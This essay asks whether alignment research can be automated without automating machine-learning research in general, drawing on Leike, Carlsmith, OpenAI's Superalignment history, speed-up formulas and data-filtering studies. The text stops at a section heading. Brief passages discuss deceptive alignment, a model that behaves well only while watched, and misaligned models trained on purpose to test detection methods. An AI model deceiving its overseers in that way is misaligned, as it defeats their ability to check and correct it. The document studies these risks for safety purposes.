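# Can alignment research be automated without automating machine-learning research in general?

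## What is the plan to automate alignment research, and what is the worry about it?

Alignment research is research on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not how intelligent or moral it is. In two examples from Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), an aligned system may try to carry out a request but not be capable enough to do it, or it may help a scammer run a phishing campaign. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems better at tasks in general, or cheaper to train and run. Both fields involve machine learning (ML), the building of programs that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

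Developers make a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, in two stages. They first train it on an enormous amount of text, then give it further training, called post-training, to shape its behaviour and skills. Both stages take compute, the computing power used to train models, run them and carry out experiments. Compute is expensive and scarce, so teams within a company compete for it.

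Few people work on AI safety. Transformer gives an estimate of about 100 full-time researchers on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 by 2025, which is still a small fraction of AI research. This shortage has led to interest in automating the work. The debate involves two kinds of AI system. An automated ML researcher can do machine-learning research of any kind, from idea to written result, with little human help. An automated alignment researcher does alignment research with little human help.

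People apply that last term to systems that cover very different shares of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses it for AI agents that train small models to do better on existing safety tests. Others use it for a system that could take over the whole job. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical from conceptual alignment research. Empirical research is designing and running experiments on alignment after deciding what to measure. Conceptual research uses argument, theory or judgement to decide what to aim for, what to measure and what a result shows. Cotton-Barratt counts the design of tests and metrics as conceptual, although the same people often do both kinds of work in the same week.

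### The plan since 2022

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, set out the plan in 2022. He borrowed the business term "minimal viable product" (MVP), which means the simplest version of a product that is still worth having. His alignment MVP was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors.

Leike had several reasons for aiming at a research assistant and not at a complete solution to alignment. People may be unable to find a complete solution on their own. A research assistant is an easier goal because it need not be smarter than the best human experts, since machines work faster than people and can try many things in parallel. Leike also held that judging an alignment idea is easier than coming up with one, so a researcher could ask a model for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best. In 2022 his team had more projects than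 staff, and automation would let an organisation turn money into alignment progress by buying compute. He thought the assistant would not even have to be fully aligned, that it could work without access to the open internet, and that it would be useful even if it only sometimes said something helpful.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), later gave the idea a stricter definition and a clearer defence. He defines an alignment MVP as an AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, which would be far smarter than any person. So if people could build the superintelligence without AI help, they could also build the MVP and then use it to help with the remaining work. They might also be able to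 build only the MVP without such help. Carlsmith does not assume that people stop contributing once they have an MVP. He uses "hand-off" for the further point at which they no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good.

OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023. Its post *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. The company would then run this researcher on vast amounts of compute to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date over that period.

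Building a first automated researcher that people could trust was itself a research programme. The team needed to train a model on work that humans find hard to judge, and for this it looked to scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge well alone. It also needed to check the finished model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. Finally, it meant to test these checks by training some misaligned models on purpose and seeing whether the checks caught them.

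In an interview with Daniel Filan that summer, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he expected to automate the work one type of task at a time, rather than one employee at a time, with humans moving to whatever tasks remained. If people still do a tenth of the work, they can produce at most ten times as much as before, and if they do a hundredth, at most a hundred times as much. Leike wanted a very large speedup, so he spoke of automating 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. He planned to have methods for aligning the automated researcher after two years and to have mostly finished the researcher itself after three. GPT-4, the current model at the time, was far from capable of this. His team had tried using it for alignment research and found it "just not very useful".

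The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of them added that nobody had ever defined the pledge, so it could have meant 5% a year for four years or next to nothing until the last year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

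The plan continued after the team ended. Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, restated it in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. He says the job is to build a model that is as good at alignment research as he and his colleagues are, and that they trust to do it more than they trust themselves. They would not have to align superintelligence directly. He thinks such a model is in sight. Anthropic wants one because safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself, according to the company's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute call automating alignment research "a leading proposal" for aligning superintelligence, but they warn against relying on it.

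OpenAI still has a plan too, but its goal is now broader. In 2023 the company wanted to build an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which will work on "deep learning and alignment" under human supervision. Alignment is now one use of a more general system. As OpenAI writes, "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher."

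### The worry

Among the main downsides of his 2022 proposal, Leike listed the possibility that a system similar to the one he wanted might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. People doing empirical alignment research spend most of their time on work that resembles ML research, so by the time a system contributes significantly to alignment, developers may already be automating ML research itself.

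He replied that ML research will very probably be automated anyway, and that the main thing holding this back is the ability of the models. If that is right, work on an alignment MVP makes no difference to the overall pace of AI progress. This addresses the objection that the plan does harm by speeding up progress, but not the question of how much time alignment researchers will have once ML research speeds up for other reasons.

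The subject came up again in the interview with Filan, when Leike himself asked whether a model good enough to take over much of alignment research could also improve its own capabilities. It could, for instance, run experiments on using compute more efficiently, and its developers could then train a much more capable successor. He granted that this story sounds appealing "on the surface" but expected it to be messier in practice. A big training run takes months, during which the developers can use the existing system for alignment research, and nobody knows how many easy efficiency gains are left.

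Set out in steps, the worry runs as follows.

1. Most alignment work is ML work.
2. A system able to do that work can do other ML work as well.
3. Such a system speeds up capabilities research.
4. Faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for alignment.

The opening premise is broader than what Leike wrote, which was only about how time is spent in empirical research. Conceptual work may take few hours and still determine whether the rest is useful. In the interview, he divided alignment research tasks into those that look like ordinary ML engineering and all the others, and he thought the second group contained a good deal. OpenAI's 2023 announcement tied alignment more closely to ML, calling superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and inviting ML experts who had never worked on alignment to apply.

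Step 2 infers what a machine can do from what the work is like. Cotton-Barratt supports this step for empirical alignment research, where he finds that the abilities needed to automate it and those needed to automate capabilities research "very heavily overlap". In its sentence about its automated AI researcher, OpenAI makes the converse claim, that a system built for ML research in general can also do alignment research. Someone could accept OpenAI's claim and still hope for a system that does alignment research and little else.

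For step 3 to happen, the system must be able to do capabilities research, and somebody must put it to work on that. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to do so, and OpenAI and Anthropic already use their models to help develop the next ones. Carlsmith describes a capabilities feedback loop, in which better AI systems drive further progress in AI. In the extreme case this becomes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement makes the next come faster. Anthropic has told prospective investors that the early part of this may be close. In its amended prospectus, quoted in Zvi's *AI #193* (2026), the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

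The time in step 4 is the time left before AI systems produce work that people can no longer follow. Leike notes that current methods rely on humans still being able to read and understand what models produce. Carlsmith expects that if capabilities research runs at machine speed while safety depends on people, who are slow and scarce, the people will run out of time unless developers hold back. Leike is optimistic, but he wrote in January 2026 that there might not be much time to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI also says that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

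The same fear is the best-known reason for the plan. If capabilities are going to speed up, human researchers alone will fall behind, so alignment needs machine labour as well. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds circular reasoning in an essay by Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki's strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences, but he also writes that no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

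### Three ways the two kinds of research could come apart

Whether the worry holds depends on how closely alignment research and capabilities research are tied together, and "separate" can mean several things here.

Separation by skill means that a system can do only one of the two. Any person who can wash plates with hot water and detergent can also wash a shirt, but a dishwasher cannot. If an AI system did good alignment research but was no use for other ML research, the two kinds of research would be separate in this sense, and step 2 would fail.

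Separation by time means that developers automate one kind of research before the other. The order and the length of the gap both matter. If developers automated alignment research first, machines would do plentiful alignment work while capabilities research still moved at its human pace. If they automated capabilities research first, the plentiful machine labour would go there while alignment research was not yet automated, which is the possibility Leike described in 2022.

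Separation by result means that the findings of one kind of research do not help the other. A baker who works out how to keep traces of nuts out of bread has not learnt how to make it rise. The two kinds of research could be separate in this way even if a single AI system became able to do both on the same day. If a company used such a system only for alignment, capabilities progress would speed up only if the alignment findings also made models more capable. This assumes that the company kept to its own rule, and OpenAI's 20% pledge is a reason to ask how firm such a rule would be.

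## How much of alignment research is ordinary machine-learning work?

The worry that alignment research can't be automated without automating ML research in general starts from the claim that most alignment work is ML work. A fair way to test that claim is to break one alignment project into parts and ask which of them a team would also need if it only wanted to make the model more capable.

### One project, step by step

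Suppose a team wants to make its company's chat model less sycophantic, meaning less prone to telling users what they want to hear. A sycophantic model might praise a poor business plan or drop a correct answer as soon as the user objects. A second team at the company wants the model to get better at fixing software bugs, which is capabilities research. Both projects are invented, as are the hours below, which only give a sense of proportion.

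| Step in the flattery project | Compared with the coding project | People's hours (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to measure | Different | 12 |
| Gather data | Same procedure, different content | 14 |
| Write training code | Same | 16 |
| Debug | Same | 20 |
| Train | Same | 8 |
| Evaluate | Same procedure, different content | 8 |
| Plot the results | Same | 4 |
| Interpret them | Similar skill, different knowledge | 10 |
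| Decide what to do next | Similar skill, different knowledge | 8 |

The coding team can use an existing benchmark. In SWE-bench, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses, a model gets a real codebase and bug report, and its change has to fix the bug and pass the project's own tests. The flattery team first has to define flattery, which doesn't include agreeing with a user who is right or praising a good poem. The team might then ask the model factual questions, have a simulated user object to the correct answers, and count how often the model abandons them. Alternatively, it might submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the grades the model gives. But a model could get a perfect score on the objection test by never changing its answers, which would make it a worse assistant. It could also pass both tests and still encourage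 someone to put their savings into a bad idea.

Once the team has a measure, most of the remaining work is routine. Someone writes prompts, generates variations on them, removes duplicates and sets some aside for testing. The coding team does the same with bug reports instead of conversations. The training code could be nearly identical. In both cases, the model produces answers, a program scores them, and training shifts the model towards the answers that scored well.

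Debugging takes the same skills in both projects, but the same bug can have different effects. If the code that loads the conversations mistakenly cuts off the last few lines, which contain the user's objection, the model has no objection to give in to. Its flattery score improves, and the team may mistake this for progress. If the same bug cut off the end of the bug reports, the coding score would probably drop and the team would look for the cause.

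Any ML engineer can run the tests used in evaluation, but choosing enough of them is harder. In a 2023 conversation with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Leike said he wanted no leakage between the methods that train a model to be aligned and the methods that check whether the training worked. All ML teams keep test data apart from training data, but Leike had a further reason to separate the two. A model that only pretends to want to help while people are watching will look the same to them as one that does want to help. Evaluation also has to check for side effects. When Anthropic reported on the AI agents that trained small models to behave better, it warned that the training may have damaged abilities nobody measured, and that its alignment tests were only proxies for real-world misalignment.

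Suppose the model backed down in 40% of the tests before training and in 10% afterwards. It may flatter less, but it may also have learnt to contradict people or to recognise questions that look like a test. A higher coding score needs interpreting too, since the model might have memorised the answers. But a customer with a broken program will notice the problem quickly, while someone who enjoys being flattered may never complain.

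In this made-up project, writing code, debugging, training and plotting take 48 of the 100 hours, and this work would hardly change if the goal were to improve coding skill instead. Gathering data and evaluating take another 22 hours and would follow the same procedure with different content. Those 70 hours are fairly ordinary ML work. The remaining 30 go to deciding what to measure, what the result means and what to do about it.

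### Where to draw the line

Leike described a similar division of tasks to Filan. His first group, ML engineering, covers what people would do if they were only trying to make AI systems more capable, such as implementing and running experiments and looking at the results. The second group, the rest of alignment research, includes working out which experiments would improve scalable oversight, how to make progress on understanding a model's internals, and what to work on next after finishing a paper.

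Leike thought there was a lot of this non-engineering work and that it was highly leveraged, because the alignment problem was still vague and confusing. Experts disagreed about which research directions were most promising, so he expected faster progress on choosing between them to have a very large effect. He saw automating those choices as his own team's job, since the ML field would take care of the engineering.

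AE Studio's later survey of alignment researchers, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, gives a similar picture of the field. Respondents generally did not believe that current research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing research agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Choosing a good direction is very valuable in such a field, but neither Leike nor the survey shows that researchers spend much of their time doing this.

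It is also hard to separate the two kinds of research using Leike's groups, because capabilities researchers have to decide which experiments to run too. Anthropic divides the work of building any leading model into engineering (code, infrastructure and overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to try next). Carlsmith likewise thinks capabilities research takes creativity, taste and skill in reading data, and is more than making a number go up. An AI system that was good at choosing the next coding experiment might well have useful suggestions for the team working on flattery.

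The part of this work most likely to be specific to alignment is choosing what to aim for and how to measure it. Besides empirical and conceptual research, Cotton-Barratt identifies a third type, direct alignment work, which means making a particular AI system more aligned. He compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering. The flattery team is doing empirical research if it wants to learn which training methods reduce flattery in general, and direct alignment work if it wants to fix the model that the company will release next month. It might use the same code for both aims.

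Direct work also includes checking training data for examples that would teach bad habits, monitoring a model during training, and using one AI system's judgements as feedback to train another. As an extreme case, Cotton-Barratt imagines a system that is already aligned enough to care about becoming more aligned, and that considers each change to itself instead of adopting whatever the training objective rewards. This would need plenty of ML engineering, but the system would do much of the alignment work itself, using its own judgement.

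Cotton-Barratt classes the design of tests and metrics as conceptual work because he is asking what AI systems will be able to take over, though he accepts that it is often the hardest part of empirical research. AI agents could plausibly design and run any experiment once they have a metric to improve, but still need people to supply the metric. Choosing a good metric is like theoretical research because there is no easy way to check progress in either.

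His types fit the flattery project well. An agent told to reduce how often the model backs down from correct answers can try a hundred training methods, but it won't learn from them that backing down was the wrong thing to count.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, cuts the work more finely. Writing for a team that both does and funds alignment research, he has four categories:

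- specified technical execution, such as running a known set of tests on a new model
- open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test for sycophancy
- formalisation, which turns a vague concern into a precise question
- strategic judgement about which directions deserve effort

Africa thinks the difficulty of formalising problems holds back most of his team's research agendas. For three of the five, the team says it has not found the right precise questions. If that is typical, faster coding would help these projects less than the time spent on coding suggests. But this is one team's view of its own work, and a team that specialises in hard conceptual problems will naturally find that those problems are the bottleneck.

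How much of the work is specific to alignment depends on which of these dividing lines one uses. Africa counts designing a sycophancy test as technical work, whereas Cotton-Barratt would call it conceptual. Carlsmith reserves "conceptual" for research that people cannot check against experiments or formal proofs by the time they need to rely on it, and he lists lower rates of sycophancy among the goals that can become a matter of raising a measured score. He also treats interpreting experiments as normal science, as in capabilities research and biology. By his standard, the ten hours of interpretation in the flattery project could count as ordinary work, bringing the ordinary total to 80 of the 100 hours.

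### The mix in different kinds of alignment research

The flattery project is close to product work, and it would be a mistake to take it as typical of the whole field.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, involves a great deal of programming. Leike told Filan that his team had found an artificial neuron, one of the small computing units in a network, that became active when a text mentioned things to do with Canada. That was only a correlation. To find out what activates the neuron, a researcher has to test it on new texts about Canada and on texts about similar subjects, then edit the Canadian content out of a passage and see whether the neuron stops responding. Each test is simple to code, and the hard part is thinking of the alternative explanations. Africa's examples of interpretability work run from routine to very unsettled. At the routine end, a researcher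 trains a standard tool for picking out features in one layer of a model. At the unsettled end, researchers disagree about what sort of mathematical object a model's "persona" is, and they can't know what to look for until they settle that. So interpretability takes ordinary ML skills, but a team that only wanted a better coding model could skip much of it.

Research on scalable oversight requires more invention at the start. One of Leike's examples was a model that critiques another model's work to help a human judge it. To test whether the critiques help, researchers plant a subtle flaw in a copy of a sound answer. They show people one of the two versions at random, with or without the critique, and record how often people find the flaw.

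The researchers can then train a version of the model to tell flawed answers from sound ones and compare its accuracy with how often the model's critiques mention the flaw. If the model can detect flaws that its critiques leave out, the oversight method is missing problems it could have caught. An ML engineer could build this in a working week. The alignment contribution was the comparison, which gives researchers something to measure even on tasks where nobody knows the right answer.

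The balance in a field can also change over time. Carlsmith classes the 2018 papers that introduced several scalable oversight methods as conceptual research, and notes that better models have since made some of these ideas testable. Testing them brings engineering problems. Africa mentions that Google DeepMind researchers working on having AI systems debate each other in front of a judge hit obstacles that were hard to foresee, such as AI juries whose verdicts were too closely correlated.

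Work on evaluations, which test what models can do and tend to do, includes both the most routine research and the least routine. Running an existing set of tests on a new model is among the most routine. Africa's example of the least routine is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because it is being watched or trained. Someone has to define this precisely enough to write a test and be confident that it detects the right thing, and most of the test's value depends on that definition.

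Theory involves the least ML. A theorist might try to define what it would mean for one model to align its successor, or prove that honest debaters win under certain assumptions. Some of this work is also routine, and Africa counts proving a minor result by a known strategy as execution, alongside running a specified experiment. But none of it resembles training a network, so the claim that most alignment research is ML work is false for theory.

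### What researchers do with their time

There seems to be no representative study of how alignment researchers spend their hours. The closest is *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment*, which reports 22 responses to a survey launched in March 2022. Respondents spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas with colleagues, writing and brainstorming. Their additional activities included coding, data analysis and listening to other people's projects.

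That result contradicts the claim that most alignment work is ML work, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only 22 people. About half of them published mainly on the Alignment Forum, a website where theoretical writing is common. The respondents were using GPT-3 in 2022. The results can't show how researchers divide their time at the large AI companies, where much of the empirical work now happens.

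The individual answers are more useful than the overall ranking because they come from people doing different kinds of research. One respondent spent 70–75% of their interpretability time coding and debugging. Another, who ran experiments in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), spent 50% of their time programming, 20% reading and 15% developing ideas. A third spent 60% of their time thinking alone, and a fourth spent 45% writing and editing blog posts, working out many of their ideas as they wrote.

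The reinforcement-learning researcher added that the time spent on ideas, the smallest share of the three, was "probably the highest impact". Someone else spent under 2% of their time discussing ideas and valued that time most. These are two people's impressions, but they fit Leike's view that the part of alignment research that isn't engineering matters more than its share of working hours.

Some of a researcher's day, such as emails and meetings, doesn't fit well into either of Leike's groups, because it is neither ML work nor specific to alignment. In *What is it like doing AI safety work*, Scott Emmons describes a typical day: reading papers in the morning, then a research meeting, emails, a weekly lab meeting, a few hours of coding and some administration.

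Newer data from outside alignment suggest how the work may divide once AI agents do much of the production. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) reports how a researcher spent about 80 hours over ten days on a project about generating exam questions. LLM agents created all the content, but the researcher still spent 52.5% of the time building and running the pipeline and 12.5% getting and formatting data. The other 35% went to framing the problem, designing the evaluation and interpreting the results. This is a single project, but its split of 65% to 35% is close to the invented 70 and 30 hours above.

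Measured by hours, much of empirical alignment research is ordinary machine-learning work, but theoretical alignment research is not. Nobody has the figures to calculate the average share across the field.

### Why a small remainder matters

Suppose AI systems take over the 70 hours and do that part 20 times faster. The 70 hours shrink to 3.5, but the other 30 are still there, so the project takes 33.5 hours instead of 100. The team gets through about three times as many projects. Written generally, where p is the share of the work that is automated and s is how many times faster that share gets:

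speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. It is also the arithmetic behind Leike's wish to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks.

| Share automated (p) | Speed-up if s = 20 | Speed-up if s is very large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 16.8 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 19.6 | 1,000 |

With 70% of the work automated, making the machines infinitely fast would barely help, because human judgement already takes up most of the remaining time. Using AI systems to halve the 30 hours of judgement would help more, cutting the whole project to 18.5 hours and raising the speed-up to 5.4. In the bottom row, almost everything is automated, so the machines' speed becomes the limit, and machines that work 20 times faster can't speed up the project more than 20 times.

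A factor of 20 is higher than the speed-ups measured so far. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 records of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by seven technical staff at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people spent. For January 2026, the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where staff chose to use the agent. With p at 0.7, that range gives an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 2.8 times.

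The formula makes several assumptions, and they don't all err in the same direction.

The speed-up of 3.0 for the flattery project holds only if automation creates no new work for people. Anthropic found that once its staff were producing much more code, human review became a bottleneck. If checking the automated work added ten hours to the project, the speed-up would fall to 2.3.

It also leaves out the time spent waiting for training runs and tests, which adds to calendar time but not to a person's working hours, and which depends on the available compute. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), AI agents prepare data, train models and submit them for grading, and waiting for training and grading took up between 35% and 95% of the elapsed time, depending on the run. If the agent's thinking took no time at all, the run with the smallest share of waiting would finish about 2.9 times as fast, and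 the run with the largest share about 1.05 times as fast. Developers with enough chips can avoid some of this waiting by using more compute or running many experiments at once.

The assumption most likely to make the formula too pessimistic is that every project needs a fixed amount of each kind of work. In practice people adapt. When experiments become cheap, a researcher may run all ten candidates instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a more general formula that allows for this. In the notation used here it is:

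speed-up = (p × s^(σ − 1) + (1 − p))^(1/(σ − 1))

The new term σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another, and the formula assumes that people divide their time optimally. If σ is 0, more of one kind cannot make up for less of the other, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. With p = 0.7 and s = 20, the speed-up is 3.0 when σ is 0, about 4.8 when it is 0.5, and about 8.1 as it approaches 1. When σ is 1 or more, a small remainder of human work no longer caps the speed-up.

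Kwa argues that Anthropic's figures rule out the possibility that coding and the rest of a researcher's job are strict complements. He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. If the two were strict complements, code output could then at most double, because any more code would be of no use. Anthropic reports eight times as much merged code per person. Combining this figure with values he considers plausible for coding speed and coding time, Kwa infers an elasticity of substitution (σ) of at least 0.5.

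He acknowledges that AI may write longer code for the same job, that people may be producing tools they barely need, that others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and that no other human has checked the maths. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

Even if Kwa is right, his evidence is about substituting code for the rest of a researcher's work, and code may not be able to replace the choice of a measure. Running all ten experiments can replace good judgement about which one to run, provided the team can recognise the best result. The flattery team recognises it by its score. If that score rewards a model for contradicting people, the team will still have finished three projects in the time of one according to the formula, but all three models will argue with their users.

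## Could an AI be built that does alignment research and nothing else?

Step 2 of the worry fails if developers can achieve separation by skill, because they could then run thousands of copies of a system that was good only at alignment research. Capabilities research would continue at the same speed as before unless the alignment findings themselves sped it up.

One objection is that coding, experiment design and reading results are general skills, which the flattery team and the coding team both need. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* sets out an argument that a good AI alignment researcher must be good at AI research and development, as well as broadly aligned and good at messy conceptual questions. The resulting suggestion is to speed up the skills alignment needs without pushing general capabilities too far. That would shift the balance between alignment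 research and general AI research without separating them.

### Do a model's skills come as a package?

The best statistical evidence for general skills comes from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and still 0.68 for two in different categories.

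Another approach is to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, this sum captures about half of the variation. All the weights are positive, and the weight for WeirdML, which gives models unusual machine-learning problems, is 0.26, close to the 0.28 for a test of competition maths. Skill at ML therefore seems to rise along with the other skills tested.

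Other analyses find an even stronger common factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds that all 28 pairings of eight benchmarks correlate positively. But the result depends on the tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) finds three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and the *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that cover too few abilities. Some of the correlation between tests also comes from comparing old models with new ones. METR's measurements cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way.

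None of this rules out a narrow system. Nearly all the models in these figures come from developers who wanted them to be good at everything, so the figures would look much the same whether or not the skills depended on one another. Similarly, supermarkets with more kinds of bread tend to have more kinds of cheese because big shops stock more of everything, but a shop can still sell only bread.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs every task, so a developer can only improve performance on all of them together. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers build them all because customers want them. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, looked like a product of the contingent world, since it was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may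 score low on Epoch's general index despite being very capable in its own field.

The scores contain a little evidence for the contingent world. After the general factor, the next largest pattern was that Claude models did well on tasks where a model acts as an agent and worse on vision and advanced maths. It was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. Comparing models with people shows more clearly that these abilities need not go together. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* finds that a single scale no longer works well once humans are included, because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI.

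Even if AI skills can be separated, there is limited hope of building an AI that does only alignment research. A developer would have to separate coding for a flattery experiment from coding for a capabilities experiment, and those are much more alike than coding and maths. Alignment research also lacks exact rules like the ones DeepMind could use to train AlphaGo, which defined what counts as a move and a win.

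### Leaving ML knowledge out of training

The most direct way to keep a skill out of a model is never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. A program searched every training document for terms on a blocklist, and the strictest version discarded any document with two or more matches. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch on what was left.

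The filtered models scored at about chance on questions about the missing subjects in one of the two test formats, and their scores on unrelated tests did not drop. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much retraining as models that had learnt the material and then been trained to suppress it. This attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that it wasn't very large.

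In later work, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was about as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents instead made it only as poor as an unfiltered model trained with around one 30th of the compute. Token filtering also slightly weakened the model in biology, a neighbouring subject they wanted to keep. The method worked better on larger models.

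*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that made the model worse at medical text. For a one-billion-parameter model, restoring the medical knowledge took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

These experiments make filtering look promising for biology and medicine, but none of them removed ML knowledge, which would be harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts from a small share of the training documents, but not on general tendencies such as toxicity. An ML engineer's skill draws on code, maths and technical writing of all kinds, so by that reasoning it is a poor candidate for filtering. A model without that skill also couldn't help with the routine ML work in the flattery project.

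A developer might try to keep a model's general ML knowledge and remove only the know-how for building stronger models, such as recipes for mixing training data or tricks for saving compute. The closest comparison is *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), in which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues gave a model small removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language. Text on each subject always updated that subject's module but updated the shared part of the network only half the time. Deleting a module left a model much like one that had never seen that subject. Removing skill in Lisp preserved nearly all the performance on the general data, which included code in other languages.

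Lisp is easy to recognise, however, whereas a paper on how to stop training runs from failing could reasonably be labelled as either alignment research or general ML research. Such labelling problems matter a great deal. When Roland and colleagues left half the training data unlabelled, ordinary filtering produced a model about as good at the unwanted subjects as a normal model 85% of the way through its training. With their modules, the figure fell to 60%. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still work if it removes text more aggressively, but here that would mean removing more of the ML knowledge that alignment research needs. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when the wanted and unwanted skills overlap substantially, clean separation may be impossible with any method.

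Filtering a subject out of a model's training data may not keep the model ignorant of it for long, either. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages that contained the answers, the models did well on questions about the subject that had been filtered out. An automated alignment researcher would have to read ML papers, and it could run experiments to find out what the papers left out. It might still be worse at this than a system trained on unfiltered data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their field, and that the same may be true of language models. The paper reports no known direct test of this in large models.

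A filtered model would also be bad at judging its own assignments. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as unfiltered ones, so it was easy to train them to refuse medical questions. But they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A model trained without ML research might likewise recognise an ML request but struggle to tell which branch of ML it came from.

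### Giving the system only small tasks

Leike told Filan in 2023 that an automated researcher would not need to pursue long-run goals. People could give it small, well-defined tasks, such as writing the code for one experiment, or reading a new paper and suggesting what to try next. A general recipe would combine the answers. For each task, the system would only have to do well over the next few thousand tokens. Developers could also train it one task at a time, with a person judging each suggestion as it came instead of waiting to see how the whole project turned out.

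Filan objected that deciding what to do next isn't really a small task, because the system has to know which project would do most to solve the overall problem. Leike agreed, but thought people could put the broader goals and context into the prompt. He also accepted that a system trained on broken-down tasks might be less capable than one trained on entire projects. That would be a serious disadvantage for a company selling a chatbot, but a research assistant used inside the company doesn't have to compete with other products.

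His reply to Filan doesn't fully remove the difficulty. If people handle the big picture themselves and delegate only individual tasks, their judgement limits the speed-up, as it did in the last 30 hours of the flattery project. If they instead put the big picture into the prompt and let the system choose the next project, the system is doing much of what a general researcher does, in shorter steps.

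Either way, the pieces are not specific to alignment. A system that can write a script to train a model on 10,000 examples and record its score every hour can do this for the flattery team or the coding team. The recipe determines what kind of research the pieces produce, and anyone with access to the system can write a different recipe. Leike proposed small tasks as a way to get useful work from a system without giving it long-run goals, and the idea makes more sense for that purpose than for separating alignment research from other machine-learning research.

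### Building single-purpose tools

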